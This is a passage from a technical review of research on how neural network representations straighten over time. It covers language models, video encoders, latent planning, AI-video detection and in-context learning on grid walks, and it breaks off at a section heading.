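Attention is a simple way to create such short-lived persistence. If the vectors would otherwise be independent, adding a fifth of the previous token's vector to each one lowers the curvature to about 112 degrees. This fits the finding that disabling attention in early layers reduces straightening. It is also consistent with the untrained network's behavior, because that network spreads its attention almost evenly over all earlier tokens, and the resulting average barely changes from one token to the next. Training could lower curvature just by concentrating attention on recent words. But mixing in a fixed share of the previous token can't be the whole explanation, because it would straighten random text as much as natural text, and in Gemma-2-27B natural text straightened more.

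Hosseini and Fedorenko proposed deciding between the two accounts by training models on artificial languages that differ in how much earlier context helps to predict the next token. If trajectories straighten in all of these languages, next-state prediction is the better explanation. If they straighten only in languages where fairly long contexts matter, slowly changing context is the better explanation.

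Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) ran the closest experiment so far, in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*. They trained a small transformer on an artificial language in which hidden symbols generate the text. Each hidden symbol produces two symbols at the level below, so five levels yield 32 tokens. A symbol one level above the tokens governs two of them, a symbol two levels above governs four, and so on. Because the experimenters know every hidden symbol, they can check which ones a layer represents and for how long.

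They found that vectors at different positions become more strongly correlated in deeper layers, and that the correlations drop where a hidden symbol's stretch of text ends. In layer 4, the persistence of the expected hidden symbols accounted for 55% to 95% of the measured correlation, depending on the distance between tokens. During training, each part of the correlation appeared when the model learned the corresponding hidden symbol.

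Cagnetta and Acevedo found a similar pattern in real language models, where the hidden structure is unknown. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each vector as a sum of a few learned features, and treated the features as stand-ins for hidden symbols. Both the features and the correlations persist longer in deeper layers. Removing the persistent features from the vectors weakened the correlations significantly, but removing a non-persistent feature did not.

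These results make the slow-context account more plausible, because they show that learning to predict text creates persistent representations of whatever currently governs the text. But they don't settle whether the account holds for curvature. Cagnetta and Acevedo describe curvature as a local form of the correlation they measure, but much of their evidence concerns correlations over long distances, which hardly affect the angle between neighbouring steps. Their main experiment also keeps the number of levels fixed, so languages with short and long predictive contexts have yet to be compared.

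Hosseini and Fedorenko also suggested looking for straightening in human brain responses to language, and Xu and colleagues did so with brain scans of nine people listening to stories. Angles computed directly from the scans showed no trend from lower to higher areas of the brain, probably because noise dominates them. Xu and colleagues therefore estimated φ for each area and converted it to an angle with their formula. By this measure, curvature was lower in prefrontal cortex than in auditory cortex by a median of 3.3 degrees. Since the angle is calculated from φ, this result means that activity changes more slowly in higher areas. The result can't show whether the brain also straightens its trajectories in a way that persistence doesn't explain.

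## 2024 to 2026: training networks to produce straighter trajectories

Since 2024, researchers have rewarded straightness while training image encoders, planning systems and language models, and compared the results with networks trained without the reward. This tests whether straight trajectories are useful, which measuring curvature in finished networks can't show because training changes many other things at the same time. Performance has usually improved with the reward, but it is less clear that straighter trajectories caused the improvement. In both planning and language, a related objective worked better than a direct penalty on curvature.

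### Preventing collapse

A network can get a perfect straightness score while discarding nearly everything about its input. If its output records only the average brightness of each frame, then in any clip that steadily brightens, the output moves along a line in one direction and its curvature is zero, whatever else the clip shows. A network could also score well while giving almost the same output for every frame, because the angles between steps don't depend on the size of the steps. Researchers call the first failure collapse to a line and the second collapse to a point. Preventing collapse requires a second training term that makes the outputs carry information.

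Goroshin, Mathieu and LeCun (2015), in *Learning to Linearize Under Uncertainty*, used frame prediction for this purpose. Their encoder turns two successive frames into vectors, linear extrapolation gives a third vector, and a decoder turns that vector into an image. Training reduces the difference between this image and the true next frame, which is impossible if the vectors contain no information about the scene. They kept a separate curvature penalty because a decoder can turn different vectors into the same image, so good predictions alone don't guarantee straight paths. They also added a few variables to represent what the earlier frames can't determine, because a network limited to a single prediction produces a blurry average of the possible frames.

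### Learning from artificial videos

Niu, Savin and Simoncelli did without the decoder in *Learning predictable and robust neural representations by straightening image sequences*. Their network processes one frame at a time and minimises

L = −(mean cosine between successive steps) + αV + βC

The variance term V measures how far the standard deviation of each output falls short of 1, averaged over the outputs. The covariance term C is the sum of the squared covariances between different outputs, divided by the number of outputs. The weights α and β set the strength of each term.

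If the network collapses to a point, V is close to its maximum of 1. If it collapses to a line, all its outputs rise and fall together. With 128 outputs of variance 1, C is 127, while the cosine term can never change by more than 2. A very short line is penalized less, but with the weights from the first experiment, α = 1 and β = 0.25, even the line with the smallest penalty adds about 0.85 to the loss. A network that satisfies both terms fully therefore has a lower loss than any line if its mean cosine is above 0.15. The two terms prevent collapse only if the training videos allow a reasonably straight alternative.

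Niu and colleagues made their training videos from still images because collections of natural video contain too few kinds of object for a fair comparison with image-trained networks. In the first set, a handwritten digit moves, changes size or rotates at a constant rate for 20 frames, and moving digits bounce off the edges. The second set has three-frame sequences, each made from a small photograph by sliding or zooming a cropping window while gradually changing the brightness, contrast and colour.

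For comparison, Niu and colleagues trained networks with the same architecture, training data, and variance and covariance terms, but with an invariance objective, which rewards similar outputs for different frames of the same sequence. They tuned the weights of each objective separately for the best recognition accuracy. They report most results as graphs, without listing the accuracies.

In the digit experiment, the straightening network's trajectories became straighter from layer to layer. In the invariance network, they became straighter at first, then more curved, and ended slightly more curved than they were in pixel space. Simple classifiers could identify the digit from the outputs of either network, but only the straightening network's outputs also revealed the digit's location, size and orientation.

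The invariance network's loss of position is expected, since its objective rewards discarding whatever changes over time. A more informative control is the one in which Niu and colleagues trained with the straightening objective on shuffled frames, and the outputs revealed little about the digits. The images and the terms that discourage collapse were the same, so the benefit must come from combining the straightness term with meaningful temporal order.

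They also tested prediction directly by extrapolating the outputs for two successive frames and reading the digit's next location, size and orientation from the result. This was much more accurate than using the previous frame's output, and nearly as accurate as reading the features from a frame the network had seen. Linear extrapolation can therefore beat predicting no change, although it can't at the average angles measured in GPT-2 XL. The predictions failed where a digit bounced or switched from growing to shrinking.

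The test favours straightening, because the videos change location, size and orientation at constant rates. As with the moving dot, a network that represents these quantities directly produces straight trajectories, except where a change reverses direction. Natural scenes have fewer quantities that change at constant rates.

Straightening also helped separate the digits, although the network never received their labels. Steps tended to be parallel when the same digit underwent the same transformation, and perpendicular for different digits. A classifier can then ignore the directions in which a digit moves or grows and identify it from the remaining directions.

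### Straightening and robustness

Adversarial training straightens trajectories as a side effect, and Niu and colleagues found that training a network to straighten trajectories also makes it more robust. On the photographs, a ResNet-18 trained to straighten withstood random noise and adversarial attacks better than the invariance network, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images. It also did better on many of 18 kinds of image corruption at their highest strength, most clearly on noise. The invariance network did better only on fog and on changes in brightness, contrast and saturation, which all resemble changes in the training sequences.

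This comparison is less closely matched than the one with digits. Niu and colleagues added a second straightness term after the network's first block because it further improved robustness, but they don't describe adding a similar term to the invariance network. Part of the advantage could therefore come from training an early layer directly.

They then added the straightness terms to four existing self-supervised methods, Barlow Twins, SimCLR, W-MSE and DINO, and trained each with and without them on the same sequences. With the terms, all four produced straighter trajectories and were more resistant to attack. This is better evidence that the added loss helps, because the original objective stays in place. It doesn't isolate the effect of straightness, though, because the change also gives the first block its own training signal. A control with a different penalty at the same two points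 would help separate these explanations.

### Straighter paths for planning

A world model is a network that predicts how actions will change a scene, and a planner uses it to choose actions that lead to a goal. In latent planning, the model predicts its own internal vectors instead of images. The planner looks for actions that bring the predicted final vector close to the vector for the goal.

This works badly if the distance between vectors is a poor guide to progress. In a U-shaped maze, two points on opposite sides of the central wall can look alike and have similar vectors, although the route between them is long. If the vectors along that route were evenly spaced on a straight line, the distance to the goal would shrink with every step.

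*Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning*, by Wang, Bounou and colleagues, trains a model to predict its next vector and adds a penalty of 1 minus the cosine between successive steps. Training treats the vector to be predicted as fixed, so the model can't lower the error by moving that vector towards the prediction. This prevented collapse in their experiments, though collapse remains possible in theory.

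One version of the model adds a small trainable network, called a projector, to a frozen DINOv2 encoder. The projector compresses each image patch from 384 numbers to 8. The table gives the success rates when the planner chooses all its actions in advance by gradient descent. Each rate is an average over three sets of 50 test episodes.

| Task | Frozen encoder | Projector, no curvature penalty | Projector with curvature penalty |
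|---|---|---|---|
| Wall (reach a point in another room) | 53% | 80% | 91% |
| U-shaped maze | 35% | 44% | 94% |
| Medium maze | 41% | 72% | 83% |
| PushT | 56% | 70% | 77% |

The projector alone accounts for more than half of the total gain on every task except the U-shaped maze. Wang and colleagues attribute this part of the gain to straightening too, because training on prediction alone already lowers curvature. The projector straightened trajectories least in the U-shaped maze, where it also helped least, which supports their explanation. But a projector can also remove visual detail irrelevant to the task, which could improve planning by itself.

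The penalty helped most with an encoder trained from scratch, raising its success rate on the wall task from 1% to 85%. Without the penalty, this encoder had extremely curved trajectories, and Wang and colleagues suspect that its features had degraded. The penalty may therefore have prevented training from failing rather than improved a sound representation. On PushT, the same kind of encoder succeeded 71% of the time with or without the penalty.

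Other results suggest more specifically that straightness improves planning. Two common alternatives to the curvature penalty, rewarding small changes between frames and separating distant frames, improved planning less. With the curvature penalty, distances between vectors closely matched the number of moves needed to cross a maze. Wang and colleagues also built a maze where touching the right wall moves the agent to the left side, and they show a successful plan that uses this shortcut. The distances can therefore reflect how the agent moves as well as how the scene looks.

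They also prove a result for a simplified model in which each state depends linearly on the last state and the action a_t:

z_(t+1) = A z_t + B a_t

Gradient descent is slow when the planner's cost is much more sensitive to some combinations of actions than to others. For a plan of K steps, the ratio of the highest to the lowest sensitivity is at most

κ(B)² × [(1 + ε)/(1 − ε)]^(2(K−1))

where κ(B) measures how unevenly different actions move the state, and ε measures how much the state changes without any action. For five steps, the second factor is 5 when ε is 0.1 and 142 when ε is 0.3.

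A trajectory can curve even when ε is small. When ε is zero, only actions move the state, so the trajectory turns whenever the action does. Wang and colleagues connect small ε to straightness by assuming that actions change smoothly.

### Should the path turn when the action turns?

Fu and Ning (2026), in *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning*, replace the curvature penalty with one that allows for turns. For each pair of steps in a short window, they minimise

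[cos(step t, step s) − cos(action t, action s)]²

Like the curvature penalty, this penalty favours parallel steps when two actions point the same way, but it favours perpendicular steps when the actions are at right angles.

They trained LeWorldModel with the curvature penalty, the action-matching penalty or neither, and tested each version on four tasks with five planners. The curvature penalty made trajectories straighter on all four tasks but consistently improved success on only two. With a planner that samples 128 candidate plans at a time, success at moving a cube rose from 59% to 75%, while success on PushT hardly changed, at 64% and 65%. Most of the other planners did slightly worse on PushT with the penalty. LeWorldModel's trajectories on that task were already fairly straight, which left little to gain.

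With the same planner, the action-matching penalty reached 79% on the cube task and 77% on PushT. Across the 20 combinations of task and planner, it beat the curvature penalty in 16, tied in 2 and lost in 2, but many of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs. This suggests that a predictable relation between actions and movement in the vector space is what helps, and straightness is a special case of that relation.

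In Reacher, a simulated two-jointed arm, two of the five planners did worse with the action-matching penalty than with no added penalty. The same action moves the fingertip differently depending on the arm's position. Fu and Ning could predict almost none of the variance in the fingertip's movement from the action alone, but 98% from the action and position together.

Comparing models gives another reason not to treat straightness as a measure of planning ability. In *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026), LeWorldModel had the straightest trajectories on average across 100 recorded sequences from the cube task, despite its lower planning success.

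CroBo shows that an encoder can combine low curvature with good robot control without any straightness term. Its trajectories on the DAVIS videos are 28 degrees straighter than DINOv2's. Lee and colleagues froze each encoder and trained a small network to choose a robot's movements from its output. Over five simulated kitchen tasks, the average success rate was 72% with CroBo and 40% with DINOv2. But CroBo's output also records where objects are, which a robot needs whether or not the trajectory is straight. Explicit training across time did not improve control in this case. When Lee and colleagues trained CroBo to reconstruct part of a later frame instead of part of the same frame, success fell or stayed the same on all five tasks.

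### Semantic Tube Prediction in language models

For language models, *Semantic Tube Prediction* (Huang, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) starts from the "geodesic hypothesis" that an error-free sequence of tokens follows the shortest path on a smooth surface of meanings, so any short stretch of its trajectory is nearly straight. Under this hypothesis, deviations from the straight path are noise, and training should keep the trajectory within a narrow tube around that path.

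Their theoretical argument for this is weak. They represent a text as one long vector with a separate block of coordinates for each token and zeros in the blocks not yet filled. Adding a token changes only that token's block, so the path turns by exactly 90 degrees at every token, whatever the text, and can't be nearly straight. The model's internal vectors could still follow straighter paths, but that is a separate assumption that only experiments can support.

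The training method is simple. For each text, it picks three token positions at random, s < r < t, takes the last layer's vectors h at those positions, and computes

1 − cos(h_t − h_r, h_r − h_s)

Training adds this loss to the ordinary next-token loss with a small coefficient, usually 0.01 to 0.08. The next-token loss helps prevent collapse because predicting different next tokens still requires different vectors. If the coefficient is too large, accuracy can fall sharply.

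The loss has a large effect on the trajectories. After ordinary fine-tuning of Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, the loss is about 1.4, which corresponds to an angle of about 114 degrees. Huang and colleagues compare this with Brownian motion, but 1.4 is closer to the 1.5 expected for independent points than to the 1.0 expected for a random walk. Training with the loss multiplied by 0.08 lowers it to 0.6, or about 66 degrees. Accuracy was highest with a multiple of 0.02, where the trajectories are less straight than at 0.08.

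The main result comes from a dataset of English descriptions paired with regular expressions (patterns for searching text). With the added loss, fine-tuning on one sixteenth of the examples matched the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning on all of them. Huang and colleagues repeated the smaller sets more often to keep the number of training steps the same, so the method reduces the number of examples needed but not the computation. Ordinary fine-tuning had the same extra repetitions, which makes the comparison fair in this respect, and it still became much less accurate when they halved the data.

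The paper presents the result as a violation of the scaling laws that relate a language model's loss to the amount of training data. Those laws mainly describe training from scratch on very large text collections, whereas this experiment fine-tunes an existing model on one narrow task. The accuracy gain is broader than the data-efficiency result, since it also appears on five other datasets and in several model families.

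It is doubtful that straighter trajectories cause the gain. Huang and colleagues also penalised curvature directly, using the average angle between neighbouring steps. Even in its best version, this penalty gave the lowest accuracy of the four types of added loss they compared. A loss based on reconstructing masked text did better, although it doesn't reward straight paths. If the benefit came from making the next vector easier to extrapolate, the direct penalty should have done well.

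Random triples usually span many tokens, so the successful loss rewards a consistent direction over a whole passage. This could help the model keep track of the answer it is constructing, or make it harder to memorise a small dataset. The two penalties also differ in that one uses the cosine and the other the angle itself, so the distance between tokens may not explain the whole difference in results. King and colleagues have also trained a small GPT-2 with a curvature penalty to study its effect on the model's uncertainty.

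### Detecting and restoring video

In *AI-generated video detection via perceptual straightening* (2025), which preceded *GEOPHYS*, Internò, Geirhos and colleagues used curvature to detect AI-generated video. According to *RADAR* (2026), this approach uses the angles between successive changes in a network's features and assumes that real videos follow less curved paths than synthetic ones.

The assumption is plausible if generated objects flicker or change shape in ways that real objects don't. A detector needs only a consistent difference between real and generated videos, so the network doesn't have to straighten real videos relative to their pixels. But frame rate and speed of motion also affect curvature, so a detector could pick up differences in how people made or selected the clips.

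The gap in curvature between real and generated videos also depends on the generator. *Detecting AI-Generated Videos with Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) reports gaps for eight generators, ranging from 8 degrees for OpenAI's Sora to 46 degrees for MoonValley, so a threshold that works for one generator may fail for another.

Changing a video's pixels can also lower its curvature. Rahimi and Tekalp (2025), in *Improving Temporal Consistency and Fidelity at Inference-time in Perceptual Video Restoration*, do this to repair damaged videos. They start from a diffusion model, which restores images by removing noise in many small steps. Because the model was trained on single images, it can invent slightly different details in each frame, which makes textures flicker. At each step, Rahimi and Tekalp pass the partly restored frames through the 2019 model of early vision, measure the curvature, and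 adjust the pixels to reduce it.

They tested this guidance on 73 DAVIS videos with several kinds of artificial damage. The table shows how the guidance changed their straightness score, where higher is straighter, and the Fréchet Video Distance, which compares the statistics of restored and real videos, where lower is better.

| Damage | Change in straightness | Change in Fréchet Video Distance |
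|---|---|---|
| Low resolution | +0.31 | +2.1 |
| Spatial blur | +0.32 | +1.7 |
| Low resolution and averaging over time | +0.47 | −5.3 |
| Spatial blur and averaging over time | +0.85 | −4.5 |
| Averaging over time only | +0.22 | −1.8 |

The guidance straightened the videos in every case, but the distance improved only when the damage included averaging over time. The distance improved with the smallest gain in straightness and worsened with two larger ones. Rahimi and Tekalp explain that the guidance mainly corrects motion, so it helps most when the damage has spoiled the motion. All these changes in distance are small compared with the distances without guidance, which ranged from about 51 to 169.

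The penalty can also blur motion, because averaging neighbouring frames lowers curvature. This happened when Rahimi and Tekalp applied it before the frames were clean enough. Their method always pushes curvature lower, but natural videos keep a good deal of curvature even in human perception. Penalising departures from the curvature of comparable natural videos would fit this evidence better.

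## January 2026: longer context straightens some tasks and not others

A language model can learn a task from its prompt without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, after reading "Q: Latvia A: Riga" and a few similar pairs, it can answer a new country with its capital. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, point out that the term can mean either few-shot learning, in which the model applies a rule from a handful of worked examples, or the gradual improvement in next-token prediction as a text gets longer.

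Hosseini and colleagues tested whether a trajectory straightens as a model learns a structure from its prompt. Trajectories straightened in continual prediction, where the model keeps extending one sequence, such as a story or a walk through a grid. In structured prediction, where the model maps separate questions to answers, the answers showed no such trend. They conclude that models learn from context in several ways, only some of which straighten trajectories. The results fit that conclusion, but the two kinds of task also differ in ways that affect how well curvature can detect learning.

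### Natural text and walks on a grid

Hosseini and colleagues studied Gemma-2-27B, an open Google model with 46 layers. As a baseline, they used 600 passages from LAMBADA, a collection of story passages whose last word people can guess only after reading the whole passage. Straightening peaked in layers 15 to 25 and was weaker when they shuffled the tokens within each passage. This baseline compares ordered text with shuffled text, while the evidence about context length comes from an artificial task.

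Park, Lee and colleagues introduced this task in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025). In the version that Hosseini and colleagues used, 36 common words such as "apple" and "bird" occupy random positions on a 6 by 6 lattice. A random walk moves from each word to a horizontal or vertical neighbour, and the model reads only the resulting list of words. The words' meanings don't indicate which ones are neighbours, so the model has to learn this from the list.

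The researchers then inserted a test walk of five words. The rest of the context contained no four-word stretch of that walk. The test walk came within the first 64 tokens in the short-context condition, and within the last 64 tokens of a list of up to 1,024 in the long-context condition. Each condition had 200 test walks. The researchers calculated curvature from the five angles formed by the test words and the two words before them.

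Hosseini and colleagues measured learning using logits, the scores that a model gives to every possible next token before converting them to probabilities. The model gave similar logits to neighbours and non-neighbours of the current word when the context was short, but clearly higher logits to neighbours when it was long.

In the middle layers, the test walks were also straighter with a long context than with a short one, by 0.75 standard deviations. If both groups follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen long-context walk is straighter than a randomly chosen short-context one about 70% of the time.

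Hosseini and colleagues also compared five context lengths from 64 to 1,024 tokens. Average straightening had a correlation of 0.99 with the neighbours' logits and 0.87 with the gap between neighbours' and non-neighbours' logits. The 0.99 is limited evidence, because any two quantities that rise steadily over five context lengths correlate strongly. The gap is the better measure of learning, since adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but its correlation falls just short of the 0.88 or so needed for significance at the usual 5% level with five points. A correlation across individual walks at one context length would be a stronger test, because differences in context length could not explain it.

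### Hidden grids and withheld transitions

In a harder version, the walk takes place on a hidden 4 by 4 lattice. Each position has four words of similar meaning, such as four animals or four foods, and each visit gives the model one of them at random. To predict well, the model has to learn which groups of words are neighbours. Contexts ran to 2,048 tokens. The model again learned to favour words from neighbouring positions, and long context again straightened the test walks (d = 1.16).

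Hosseini and colleagues then withheld some transitions from the context. For example, it might show animals followed by foods many times, but never one particular animal followed by one particular food. The model still favoured the withheld transitions when they appeared in a test walk, though less strongly than transitions it had seen. These walks were also straighter than short-context ones (d = 0.6).

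This rules out the simplest explanation, that the model only repeats exact word pairs from the context. But the model may not have inferred the hidden positions from the walk alone. The words at each position had similar meanings, so it could have generalised from one animal to another using what it learned in training. Grouping unrelated words at each position would remove this cue.

### Why a random walk cannot reward extrapolation

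The grid results fit the straightening hypothesis poorly. The walk chooses its next neighbour at random, so a walk that has just moved right is no more likely to keep moving right, except where the edge of the lattice limits its choices. The best prediction ignores the last step and gives equal probability to every neighbour of the current word.

Trajectories can still become straighter as the model learns the grid. If each vector depended only on its own word, and all the words were equally far apart, a turn through three different words would measure 120 degrees. On this grid, 30% of moves go straight back to the previous word, which is a turn of 180 degrees, so the average would be 138 degrees. If each word's vector instead gave its exact position on the grid, the average would fall to 97 degrees, which is still more than a right angle.

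Straightening in this task therefore probably reflects neighbouring words moving closer together relative to words two steps apart. Park and colleagues had already observed such a rearrangement in Llama-3.1-8B. They averaged each word's vectors over recent occurrences and measured Dirichlet energy, the sum of squared distances between the averages for neighbouring words. This energy fell as the context grew, and plots of the averages came to resemble the grid. Curvature and Dirichlet energy may largely measure the same change.

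### Map or by-product

Park and colleagues suggest that the model rearranges its representations to predict the walk. Arditi argues for a simpler mechanism in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*. An induction circuit combines two kinds of attention head. Previous-token heads copy information about each word into the vector of the word after it. Induction heads use this information to find what followed the current word earlier in the text, and predict it again. Because successive words in the walk are always neighbours, every word this circuit retrieves is a valid next step.

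Arditi tested this in Llama-3.1-8B on a 4 by 4 grid, where the model normally gives about 90% of its probability to valid next words. Disabling the 32 strongest induction heads lowered that share to about 40%, and disabling the 32 strongest previous-token heads lowered it to about 30%. Disabling 32 random heads left it at about 85%. The grid-like arrangement remained without the induction heads but broke down without the previous-token heads. Arditi proposes that the arrangement is a by-product of previous-token heads mixing each word's vector with its neighbours' vectors.

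To illustrate, Arditi gave every word a random vector and added the average of its neighbours' vectors to it. This single step was enough to produce a grid-like plot. It also straightens trajectories. For words with four neighbours each, it reduces the turning angle through three different words from 120 degrees to between 102 and 104.

The by-product account does not easily explain the timing. Previous-token heads work from the start of the text, but the grid-like arrangement appears only after many tokens, as Arditi acknowledges. A fixed amount of mixing would also straighten short-context and long-context walks equally.

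To test for copying, Hosseini and colleagues included a condition in which the exact test walk also appeared once near the start of the long context. This left straightness unchanged (d = 0.007) and barely changed the neighbours' logits (d = 0.10). They infer that the model doesn't rely only on copying. However, the 6 by 6 lattice has 120 possible moves between words, so a walk of about 1,000 words already makes each move about eight times, and one more appearance adds little for a circuit that copies word pairs. The result is evidence against copying longer stretches of text, which Arditi's account doesn't require.

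In the blog post *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, jackransome tested whether the model uses the grid-like pattern. Removing three directions that contained most of the pattern lowered the probability assigned to valid next words from 89% to 70%, while removing three random directions had no effect. Removing the pattern also reduced performance further when the strongest copying heads were already disabled. This suggests the model uses part of the pattern, although the three directions could also carry other information about the words.

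A model can represent a grid accurately without using it. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, gave similar walks to three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13B in two formats. The models reliably chose a valid next word when they continued the walk directly, but often failed when the walk was in a user's message and they had to answer after a few formatting tokens. The grid was equally visible in their representations in both formats. Lepori and colleagues did not measure curvature, but their result shows why a geometric change during learning is weak evidence that the model relies on that change.

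### Three supporting measures

Hosseini and colleagues checked the main grid result with three other measures, all of which changed in the expected direction. Two of them use the principal components of the seven points. Let λ₁, λ₂, … be the variances along those components, from largest to smallest. Then

effective dimensionality = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

elongation = 1 − λ₂/λ₁

If the points vary equally along two directions, their effective dimensionality is 2 and their elongation is 0. If they lie on one line, both values are 1. With long context, effective dimensionality fell (d = 1.37) and elongation rose (d = 0.93).

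The third measure, Menger curvature, is 1 divided by the radius of the circle through three successive points. *The Geometry of Reasoning* (2025) recommends it because it depends on the lengths of the steps as well as the angle between them. But Hosseini and colleagues first rescale every step to length 1, so their values depend only on the angle.

What remains is a function of the angle. If the path turns by an angle c, a triangle with two sides of length 1 has an area of sin(c)/2, and its third side has length 2 cos(c/2). Menger curvature is four times the area divided by the product of the three sides:

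4 × [sin(c)/2] / [1 × 1 × 2 cos(c/2)] = 2 sin(c/2)

This is also the error of linear extrapolation with equal steps. It rises from 0 for a straight path to 2 for a full reversal, although the paper labels the scale the other way round, with 2 for points on a line. It depends only on the angle, so it can't independently confirm the result.

The effect was nevertheless larger for 2 sin(c/2) (d = 1.39) than for the angle c (d = 0.75), possibly because 2 sin(c/2) hardly changes near 180 degrees. Walks that double back more often than others would then add less scatter to the average, so the same shift would give a larger d.

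Effective dimensionality and elongation add information, but they don't depend on the order of the points. The table compares the four measures for seven points in a high-dimensional space.

| Path of seven points | Mean angle | Menger curvature, unit steps | Effective dimensionality | Elongation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent points | 120° | 1.73 | 6 | 0 |
| Random walk with independent steps | 90° | 1.41 | 2.3 | 0.74 |
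| Straight line, steady pace | 0° | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Back and forth between two points | 180° | 2 (limit) | 1 | 1 |

Effective dimensionality and elongation can't distinguish a steady straight line from a path that reverses at every step. They also differ greatly between independent points and a random walk, even though a random walk has no persistent direction. Their changes in the grid task therefore support the idea that nearby words in the walk come to have similar vectors, but they don't show that the path has become easier to extrapolate.

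### Few-shot prompts

To test structured prediction, Hosseini and colleagues gave the model prompts with eight solved examples and a ninth to solve. They kept only the prompts that the model answered correctly. The tasks included naming capitals, giving antonyms, counting colour words in a list of animals and choosing the last of five words. The researchers divided each example into the question ("Q: Latvia"), the transition (the line break and "A:") and the answer ("Riga").

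In the capitals task, the transition became steadily straighter from example to example (F = 152.7, where a value close to 1 means the examples don't differ systematically). The answer showed no sign of a trend (F = 0.67, p = 0.72). The question became much less straight after the first example (d = 2.18) and then changed little. Hosseini and colleagues take this drop to mean that the model detects the format and stops processing the question as a continuation of the text. But the first question is also the only one with no text before it.

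In most of the other tasks, the transition also became straighter, while the curvature of the answer showed no consistent change. In the task of choosing the last of five words, both the transition and the answer first became less straight and then recovered. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that the fixed template straightens because it is predictable, while the model works out the answer by a mechanism that curvature doesn't capture.

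Short answers are one reason for caution. A one-token answer has an angle only if the two preceding tokens are included, as in the grid task, and that angle depends partly on the template. A single angle also varies more than an average of five. If the angles vary independently, the shift that gave d = 0.75 in the grid task would give only about 0.34 here, so the experiment could miss it.

The position of the answer matters too. A language model predicts each token from the vector of the token before it, so it predicts the start of "Riga" at the colon, which Hosseini and colleagues count as part of the transition. The vector for "Riga" is used to predict whatever follows.

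In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) copied the vector at that colon from a few-shot prompt into a prompt with no examples, and the model could then often do the task. Vectors from most other template tokens did not have this effect, although a simple classifier could identify the task from many of them. The vector at the colon also became more effective when the few-shot prompt contained more examples.

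The transition could therefore straighten because the model learns the task as well as the template. Prompts with the usual template but randomly reassigned answers would help separate the two. If the transition straightened just as much in these prompts, the effect would not require learning the correct rule. Some of the tasks that Li and colleagues studied have longer answers, such as the antonyms of three words in a row, which would also provide more points for measuring curvature.

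### Riddles

The riddle task used 98 multiple-choice riddles from BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tests. Hosseini and colleagues compared riddles presented alone with riddles that followed eight solved ones. With the solved examples, the list of choices became straighter (d = 1.8) and the answer became less straight (d = 1.0), while the straightness of the question did not change significantly.

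Noisy measurement of short answers could hide a straightening effect, but it would not produce a large change in the opposite direction. So the riddle result is better evidence than the few-shot result that preparing to answer doesn't always straighten a trajectory. We still can't infer much from it about how the model solves riddles. After eight examples, the model has also learned to predict a letter in a fixed format, which could change the angles whether or not its reasoning improves. Hosseini and colleagues give no accuracy figures for the riddles, so we can't tell how much the examples helped.

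### Several mechanisms for learning from context

Hosseini and colleagues compare the model to a Swiss Army knife, with different tools for different tasks. Studies of attention heads support this comparison more directly than curvature does. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) identified attention heads that carry a compact representation of a few-shot task, called a function vector. Yin and Steinhardt compared these heads with induction heads in 12 models. Disabling the function-vector heads sharply reduced few-shot accuracy. Disabling induction heads had little effect in models with more than a billion parameters, as long as the strongest function-vector heads stayed intact.

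The pattern reversed for improvement over a long text, which Yin and Steinhardt measured as the drop in the model's prediction error from the 50th token to the 500th. In models with at least 345 million parameters, this drop depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads, although the difference shrank in larger models. The grid task resembles this kind of learning, since the model improves by reading more of the same sequence. The two mechanisms are related, however, because many function-vector heads behaved like induction heads earlier in training.

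Function vectors could also explain why learning a task might leave curvature unchanged. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* that the function vector from several examples is approximately a weighted sum of contributions from the individual examples. If a model added such a vector to every token, the whole trajectory would shift without changing any of its angles. If it added the vector only at the colon, the few angles that involve the colon could increase or decrease. The representations could therefore still reflect what the model learned even if the trajectory doesn't straighten.

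The contrast between continual and structured prediction still needs to be tested with the same content. The grid task repeats its words throughout the context and supplies more angles, while the few-shot prompts keep introducing new words. Measuring curvature in the two formats that Lepori and colleagues used would remove much of this difference, because both use the same kind of walk.

Hosseini and colleagues also studied only the Gemma 2 family, and they varied the text without directly altering the trajectories. Their results therefore show that straightening accompanies better predictions on the grid task, but not that it causes them. King and colleagues later altered curvature directly in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, though they used LAMBADA passages instead of grids.

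## April 2026: whether curvature affects a language model's uncertainty

If straight trajectories help a language model predict, the model should be more certain of the next token where its trajectory has been straighter. King and colleagues tested this in April 2026 by measuring how curvature and uncertainty vary together, altering curvature inside trained models, and training small models to have more or less of it. The results mostly go in the predicted direction, but the effects are small. Altering a trajectory also alters what the current token's vector contains, so the experiments don't isolate curvature as the cause.

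This appears to be the first direct test of the link, though earlier work assumed it. *Trust in One Round* (2026), which estimates how far one can trust a model's answer, assumes that trajectories are smooth when the model is confident and irregular and highly curved when it is uncertain.

### Contextual curvature and next-token entropy

For token k at a given layer, contextual curvature, the average of the last three angles, is

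C_k = (c_(k−4) + c_(k−3) + c_(k−2)) / 3

where c_i is the angle formed by the points i, i+1 and i+2. The last of the three angles ends at token k itself, so the measure uses only text that the model has already read.

The measure of uncertainty is next-token entropy. If the model gives each possible next token w a probability P(w), then

H = −Σ P(w) log₂ P(w)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose a model considers four continuations possible and gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The entropy is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.375 + 0.375 = 1.75 bits. If all four were equally likely it would be 2 bits, and if the model were certain of one of them it would be 0.

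Entropy differs from surprisal, which depends on the token that comes next. In the example, surprisal is 1 bit if the most likely token follows and 3 bits if one of the least likely does. Entropy is the average surprisal over all possible next tokens, weighted by the model's probabilities. If the model gives nearly all the probability to one token and a different one follows, entropy is low and surprisal is high.

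### A correlation of 0.15

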